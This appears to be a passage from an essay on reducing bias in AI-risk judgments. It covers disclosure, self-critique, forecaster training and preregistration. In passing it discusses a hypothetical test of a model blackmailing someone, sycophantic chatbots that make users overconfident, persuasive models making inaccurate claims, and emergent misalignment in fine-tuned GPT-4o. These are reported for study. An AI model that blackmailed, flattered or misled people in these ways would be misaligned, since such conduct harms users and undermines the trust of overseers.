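In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, under strict instructions to keep the problems secret. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a record score of 25% on the test. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's connection with the test emerged the same day. A new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark", which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

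The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for transparency. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said that Epoch AI had not yet verified it and was still preparing problems that OpenAI had not seen.

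Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would have the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI had not done so systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

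Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part on those terms. Some commenters thought contributors had wanted to help warn the public about dangerous capabilities, and had instead given OpenAI a tool for improving its models. With earlier disclosure, readers in December could also have treated the 25% score as weaker evidence of how o3 would perform on new problems, asked OpenAI how it had used the data, and waited for a result on the unseen set. A company that holds the problems and answers can raise a model's score without training on them, by testing many experimental versions and keeping the changes that help. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

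The December acknowledgement disclosed an interest, but readers, like the reviewers in the medical trial, could do little with it. They needed to know who held the solutions, because that changes how probable a high score would be if the model were weaker than it looked, and therefore changes the likelihood ratio.

### From money to conviction

A researcher's conviction that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, resembles a financial interest in some ways. It can bias a judgment in a known direction by an unknown amount, so readers, like the estimators, do not know how much to correct for it. Disclosure could also affect researchers in both of the ways it affected the advisers. A worried researcher who admits this on the first page may then feel free to choose a likelihood ratio of 10 over one of 4, or may choose it because sceptics will discount the paper anyway.

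Unlike the coin-jar advisers, a researcher usually believes the conclusion. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4 and their private estimates by only 16 cents, so it mainly widened the gap between what they thought and what they wrote. A sincere researcher has less of a gap, so disclosure may do less damage. But readers may find sincere bias harder to correct. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

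The benefit of disclosure in *Nothing to Declare* came mainly from advisers who refused the conflict of interest. It probably does not carry over to priors, because researchers cannot turn those down as they can a grant.

A researcher's conviction may also be correct. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, point out that much of the earlier research paired conflicts of interest with bad advice, as in the coin-jar experiment, where conflicted advisers profited only from wrong answers. A researcher may be worried because of good evidence, and readers who automatically discount the worry will lose that evidence. A stated prior is more useful here than a declared interest because it is a number. The coin-jar note would have helped far more if it had included the adviser's private estimate.

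Readers might also correct for bias better when they can compare opposing views. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from one without a conflict. This seemed to work only if people received both advisers' advice together, each with a disclosure, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Disputes about AI risk rarely have an adviser whom both sides accept as neutral.

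Social pressure could complicate disclosure within a small field. In one experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, 52% of people followed bad advice when the adviser hid a conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it, because refusing felt like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports a similar discomfort after both financial and nonfinancial disclosures, mostly in medical scenarios. A stranger reading a paper would probably feel little of this pressure, but a colleague the author has asked for comments might. No experiment appears to have asked researchers to declare a prior or a worldview and then measured whether their conclusions became more extreme, or whether readers corrected for the disclosure by the right amount.

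## Arguing against one's own view: laboratory tasks and forecaster training

When researchers disclose a bias, readers have to correct for it. Researchers can also try to correct it themselves before publishing, by looking for reasons their conclusion may be wrong. Psychologists have tested several ways of getting people to do this, from a one-sentence instruction to a short course for forecasters.

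### Why "be fair" did not work

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students two studies of capital punishment, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Supporters and opponents each found the study that supported their view more convincing, and reading the mixed evidence moved the two sides further apart.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, used the same kind of materials to look for a remedy. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The students who tried to be unbiased judged the evidence much as students without special instructions did, and their views also polarised. Those who considered the opposite showed neither biased evaluation nor polarisation.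 In a second experiment, participants chose interview questions to learn about a stranger's personality. People checking whether someone is an extravert tend to ask about things like parties, which makes almost anyone sound extraverted. Considering the opposite again reduced the bias more than an instruction to be fair.

The general instruction probably failed because it gave the students nothing new to do. A student who thinks the opposing study is badly designed believes a low rating is fair, and most people already consider themselves less biased than others. The specific instruction made students give a second rating, for an imagined result, that they could compare with the first. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, similarly conclude from earlier research that teaching people about biases is the cheapest way to reduce them but apparently the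 least effective, and that teaching them a procedure for checking works better.

The same check can test the likelihood ratios in the blackmail example. The percentages behind the worried researcher's ratio of 10 imply that 60% of dangerous models and 96% of harmless ones would not blackmail anyone. If the model had refused, the researcher's estimate should therefore have fallen from 50% to 38%. A researcher who would have dismissed the refusal because the model had recognised the test is treating a refusal as equally probable for both kinds of model. Blackmail must then also be equally probable for both, which makes the ratio 1.

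Listing counter-arguments also reduces anchoring, which a warning did not significantly reduce in Cain and Moore's experiment. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against the figure they had just heard, and this reduced the figure's influence on their judgments. In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and the counter-arguments were additive, so the arguments offset some of the distortion but did not prevent it.

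Lord and colleagues measured whether students treated both sides alike, not whether they were right about deterrence. A person can be even-handed and still wrong, so evidence that arguing against one's own view improves accuracy has to come from tasks with known answers.

### Guessing again on the assumption of error

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then unexpectedly asked them for a second set of dates. About half the students guessed again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate on that basis. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two dates for each event.

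Averaging two estimates helps when their errors partly cancel out. Suppose the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110. Any second estimate between 70 and 110 makes the average more accurate than the first estimate, so a second estimate that errs in the other direction can be almost three times as far off as the first and still help.

| Second estimate averaged with the first | Reduction in error | Cases where the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth |
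|---|---|---|
| The same student, guessing again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same student, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The 4.1% gain is a medium-sized effect (0.53 standard deviations), but it is small compared with the first estimates' typical error of about 130 years. Of the 50 students who assumed their first estimates were wrong, 36 benefited and 12 did worse. Asking someone else helped nearly twice as much.

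White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that even this advantage depended on the measure. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, while those who assumed their first answer was wrong did so 1% of the time. A repeated answer counts as no gain, and the difference between the groups disappeared under measures unrelated to the share of repeated answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact and belongs in the comparison, but conceded that the advantage of their instructions depends on how one measures accuracy.

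Asking people to decide whether their first guess was too high or too low may even do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants, who estimated survey answers, basketball results or stock prices. Some had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. This made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first. On most questions, where the right answer was not extreme, averaging the two guesses then helped less, and sometimes it hurt. It helped more on the few questions with extreme answers.

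Gaertig and Simmons explain this with an imaginary guesser, Sally, whose guesses scatter around the truth. If her first guess is too high, a fresh guess will probably be lower, and the average of the two is closer to the truth than her first guess 64% of the time. If she has to say whether her first guess was too high or too low and has no idea, she adjusts from that guess and goes the wrong way half the time. The average is then closer only 44% of the time. Likewise, a worried researcher who puts a risk at 80% and then tries to assume that estimate is wrong could revise it to 90% as easily as to 60%.

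A large preregistered replication confirmed the more basic finding that the average of two guesses by one person tends to be more accurate than one guess. A delay between the guesses increases the gain, but expertise may remove it. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, participants estimated how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy among novices but not after 12 practice trials with feedback, because practised guessers gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging across different people still helped.

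Taking another person's viewpoint lets people choose a direction without guessing. Herzog and Hertwig report similar gains for forecasts of the 2007 Swiss election when people made one forecast as themselves and another as someone unlike them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Tap Into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* recommends answering again as a friend one often disagrees with.

### Imagined failures and appointed opponents

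In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. He cited *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But their experiments examined the length of people's explanations and the kinds of reasons they contained, and did not test whether the reasons were correct, so the 30% cannot be a gain in accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated an event as certain, while placing it in the past or the future mattered little.

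*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that a premortem reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. An AI safety team that imagines its evaluation was misleading might therefore blame an unexpected change to the model before considering that it chose a bad scenario.

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view, whether or not that member believes the arguments. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared this role with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The experimenters had written the arguments that appeared to come from the other members. Two members agreed with the participant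 that the award should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mainly prompted participants to think of further support for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what participants knew about the advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate's real opinion matched the assigned one, some knew that it did not, and some did not know the advocate's real opinion. A sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of these advocates. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

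*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared appointing a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which a group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups working on a planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods are artificial, so this result does not contradict Nemeth's. A laboratory that wants its claims about scheming challenged would do better to invite a researcher who doubts them than to appoint a devil's advocate who accepts them.

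### Too many counter-arguments

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that trying to list many reasons against one's own view can strengthen it. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers then asked students to list either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won, and to estimate a probability. The table gives the average probability students assigned to the outcome they had read about, or to either side's victory if they had read no outcome.

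| | No outcome given | Outcome only | Outcome and two thoughts | Outcome and ten thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (56 students) | 45% | – | 55% | 76% |
| Experiment 2 (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Students asked for ten thoughts produced about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second, and rated the task as much harder than students asked for two did. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended differently in only a few ways. Asking for two thoughts did little good either. In the second experiment, the four-point difference between two thoughts and none was not statistically significant.

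A worried researcher who tries to list ten ways a harmless model could produce the blackmail transcript might run out after four and conclude that harmless explanations are rare, when the difficulty may only reflect tiredness or unfamiliarity with the model. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently. The long list again increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while considering other outcomes had the same effect as a long list.

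These experiments come from one group of collaborators. Journals retracted several of Sanna's later papers after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn questioned the data in 2012, so the backfire effect needs independent replication more than most findings do. The experiments also concern events whose outcomes people already knew, whereas forecasters don't yet know the outcome.

### Training forecasters

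The best evidence about real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could revise their estimates until the question closed. The project randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

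In the first year, the training took about 45 minutes and came in two versions. Scenario training, which resembled red-teaming one's own view, taught people to question their assumptions, imagine best and worst cases and consider more possible futures. Probability training taught them to start from a comparison class (similar cases with known outcomes), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries and 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons, but policymakers treated the claim as certain. Later versions combined the two courses and added political advice, such as learning what the most powerful people involved want.

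The project used the doubled version of the Brier score, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50. Chang and colleagues report these averages for people who worked alone:

| Season | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenario) |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

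The first season's gain is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster whose predictions are all at 70% and one whose predictions are all at 75%. That is modest, but large for less than an hour of training, and it lasted a season of eight to ten months. The project revised the course each year, so the results do not show whether a single session would help for longer. Trained forecasters were also less overconfident.

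Chang and colleagues excluded forecasters who had attempted 30 questions or fewer. Trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year, so this exclusion may mean that the groups in the table differ in more than their training. But Mellers and colleagues did not apply the cut-off, and they also found that training improved accuracy in the first two seasons.

It is harder to tell which part of the training worked. Mellers and colleagues found probability training better than scenario training in the first season, but Chang and colleagues found no difference between them. In the last season, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate, averaging 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.49 in the untrained group. Forecasts for which people had consulted other perspectives averaged 0.63. People may look for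 other perspectives when a question puzzles them, so this does not show that doing so is harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that self-criticism produced the gain.

In AI safety, comparison classes are less useful for unprecedented events than for narrow questions, such as how often an alarming test result holds when the prompt is reworded.

### Teams and superforecasters

Teamwork improved forecasts more than training did. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and others exchanged reasons and criticism in online teams of up to 25. In the first season, the teams were the most accurate and the people without any contact the least. For the second season, the project also put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues give average Brier scores for questions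 that stayed open for at least a month:

| 2012–13 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The advantage of teams fits Herzog and Hertwig's finding that another person's estimate helps more than one's own second guess. Team members could also share news, so the gain did not come from criticism alone. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the project chose them for their accuracy and had no equally good group that kept working alone, so we cannot separate the effect of the elite teams from the members' skill. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

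The methods failed on at least one question. In September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for earlier periods of the same length, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to average forecasts of about 15% and 19%. In a field concerned with rare disasters, a few such misses could matter more than many small gains, though a single miss does not discredit a method.

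All these forecasters received scores within months, since questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Forecasters could use the scores to see which of their habits led to errors, and researchers could see which training worked. Forecasts of existential risk provide neither kind of feedback, so the tournament cannot show that its methods improve such forecasts.

### Language models as critics

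A language model can argue against any view at any time, which makes it a convenient substitute for a sincere opponent. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested models as assistants to 991 participants answering six forecasting questions. One group could consult a model instructed to reason like a superforecaster, another a model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Excluding one unusual question, the gain was 41% for the superforecaster assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. Since even the overconfident assistant helped, much of the benefit probably came from receiving information and a number from a capable model, not from having one's reasoning criticised.

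*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. After short conversations with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. A chatbot that challenged them made their views less extreme and less certain. But people preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, while they saw the challenging one as highly biased, so people who choose their own assistant may not choose a critic. The agreeable chatbots raised certainty mainly by presenting one-sided facts, so a researcher who asks such a model to check an argument may receive a list of supporting evidence and mistake it for a review.

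Explicitly telling the model to disagree avoids that problem but creates another. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked the models' factual claims. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A researcher can limit this risk by asking the model for objections with checkable evidence and verifying each one before changing an estimate.

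## Writing predictions down before the result is known

Researchers who argue against their own views, alone or with a chatbot, can still decide afterwards what the evidence should have looked like. Preregistration limits this because readers can compare the paper with the plan the researchers recorded beforehand.

### What a date prevents

Suppose a team tests a drug that does nothing, using a method that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the team measures ten unrelated outcomes instead of one and reports whichever looks best, its chance of an apparent success rises from 5% to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even an honest team may believe, after seeing the data, that the successful outcome was the sensible one to study.

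Choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results lowers the likelihood ratio. If a useful drug would succeed on a single outcome 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, a success has a ratio of 16 and should take a reader from 50% to 94% confidence that the drug works. With ten outcomes to choose from, a useful drug will almost certainly succeed on at least one, but a useless drug will do so about 40% of the time, so the ratio is only about 2.5 and the same reader should stop at 71%. A reader who sees only the published outcome cannot tell which ratio applies unless the study was preregistered.

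Writing predictions down does not make the question a good one. The worried researcher and the sceptic could both register their percentages for the blackmail test, and the scenario might still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. Writing predictions down also does not make different researchers choose the same analysis. The teams in the immigration study all submitted plans and still reached opposite conclusions.

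### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. The primary outcome, the main measure of success, was recorded in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication for every trial published from 2000 onwards and for none of the earlier ones.

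| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Paper names a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of these trials, not far from the earlier rate.

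Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry funding was common after 2000, but it should have made successful results more likely. They could not rule out that improvements in ordinary care had left new treatments less to add, or that the institute's closer control over trial design mattered. They do not claim that registration caused the decline.

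Some of the decline in successes may also have come from later trials using outcomes that are harder to change. In the list of trials, ten of the 17 early successes concerned intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of this kind. But successes on outcomes such as death, stroke or heart attack also fell, from seven early trials to one later trial. In addition, 12 of the later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their investigators must have registered them while they were under way, which is a weaker safeguard than registering at the start.

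### Registered reports and a retracted paper

A registered report goes further than preregistration because reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. This also addresses publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish successes and leave failures unpublished.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

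The 96% success rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% would succeed. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives could plausibly explain the gap. The comparison can't separate these two causes, so it doesn't show how much preregistration would achieve in journals that still prefer successes. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as other people's surprising findings, which would fail more often under any rules.

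Replications give independent evidence that the older literature contains too many successes. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size. Overall, the replications produced a significant result in the original direction for 151 findings (55%).

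Preregistration helps only if someone checks the record. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that findings replicated well when laboratories used rigorous practices, including preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had led to an investigation that lasted more than seven months.

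*An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes a retraction notice, which says that the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the retracted article's title, although the article said they had. The notice also says that they chose outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and misstated what the project was originally meant to test. One of them, Brian Nosek, is among the best-known advocates of preregistration. Expertise in the method evidently did not prevent these problems, and the article's claim to be preregistered falsely reassured readers until two outsiders examined it closely.

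### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Researchers can also record predictions about events they do not control. In November 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, looked for a question about which their views of AI progress led them to different predictions. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

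Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

The likelihood ratio can also compare two forecasters. It is the probability the first gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave. The base-2 logarithm expresses this ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of the forecaster who gave the higher probability.

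| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 16/8 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 92/84 = 1.1 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

By this arithmetic, a reader who trusted both men equally would put 67% of their trust in Yudkowsky after a gold, or 52% in Christiano without one. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he gave a higher probability to an outcome both considered unlikely. Christiano invited him to raise his probability beforehand if he wanted more credit. At 32%, he would have gained two bits from a gold but lost 0.44 bits without one.

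In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved "yes", Christiano agreed with the resolution, and Yudkowsky won the bit of credit at stake.

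Neither forecast was accurate. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Some people's estimates were close to 50%. Soon after the post appeared, one reader reported betting the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Others, including most forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, also underestimated the machines.

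The wording caused some trouble because both men had earlier spoken of "the end of 2025", which would have allowed five more months than a test at the July contest. On the page of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that it use the version about an AI built before the Olympiad, because that version was more precise. The July result satisfied both versions. If the first gold had come from a model built in November, it would have satisfied only one, and the two sides could have argued at length about the terms.

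### Why one bit settles little

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about much more than mathematics. For example, Yudkowsky considers a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming AI capability, more likely than Christiano does. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's broader view a 10% probability would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to reach 90%. That is more than six bits, or seven wins in a row like this one. Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

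The single bet was also a poor test of the dispute. Christiano wrote that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Machine theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it, so the outcome was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth where many people compete. Each man had thought about the question for perhaps a few hours. When a reader objected that doubling one's relative trust in Yudkowsky was far too much and proposed a factor of about 1.05, Christiano largely agreed and moved his own figure to a footnote.

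The pair had trouble finding better questions. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would also be taking a risk, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that he could not lose such a bet until just before the catastrophe.

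The most useful part of the post may be Christiano's account of how a gold would change his mind, which committed him to an interpretation of the evidence as well as to the 8% forecast. He wrote that his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. The post explains the reasoning behind these figures only briefly, though, and when the result came, one reader commented that they had lost track of the models that had produced the disagreement.

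### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. Before the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for a task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

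The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, after describing the design and the projects to them, and offered payment for accuracy.

| Estimate | When | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Before the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Before the result | −38% |
| The developers | Before each task | −24% |
| Measured | – | +19% |
| The developers | After the study | −20% |

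AI made the developers slower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but every group had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers' predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

The developers' predictions also improved the measurement. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, according to the developers' predictions. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI. They could make this adjustment only because the developers had made their predictions before the random assignment.

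Interviews at the end would have given the opposite answer, because after months of work the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experience had barely corrected their forecast. Hindsight would have hidden the experts' error. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was probably due partly to the developers' familiarity with their code and to the size and complexity of the projects, which makes the result look predictable in retrospect. But the experts had information about the projects when they forecast a saving of nearly 40%.

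The trial tested AI tools from the first half of 2025 on large, mature projects, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

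METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The random assignment that made the first trial convincing became harder to carry out as developers came to rely on AI.

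In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents put the current value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on the question (METR, 2026). Looking back, they put the figure for March 2025, during the first trial, at 1.3. The trial does not refute these estimates, because it measured speed rather than value and involved different people. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered the gap between perceived and measured gains. Respondents also forecast a figure of 2.5 for March 2027. That forecast can be compared with next year's answers, though a match between two sets of self-reports would not show that either is right.

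### A surprise that researchers recorded in advance

In early 2025, Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues published a result they called emergent misalignment. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests.

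Before releasing the paper, the team asked AI and safety researchers to predict the outcome of such an experiment, without telling them that the result was surprising. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Evans said that "people really did not predict this kind of thing". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no earlier theory that had predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another team, cites the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

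Nobody could have collected this evidence after the paper was published. A researcher who has long expected training to produce strange side effects may sincerely feel that the result confirms their view, but that expectation fits thousands of possible results, so it gives little probability to this one. The survey asked respondents about this particular case before they knew the result.

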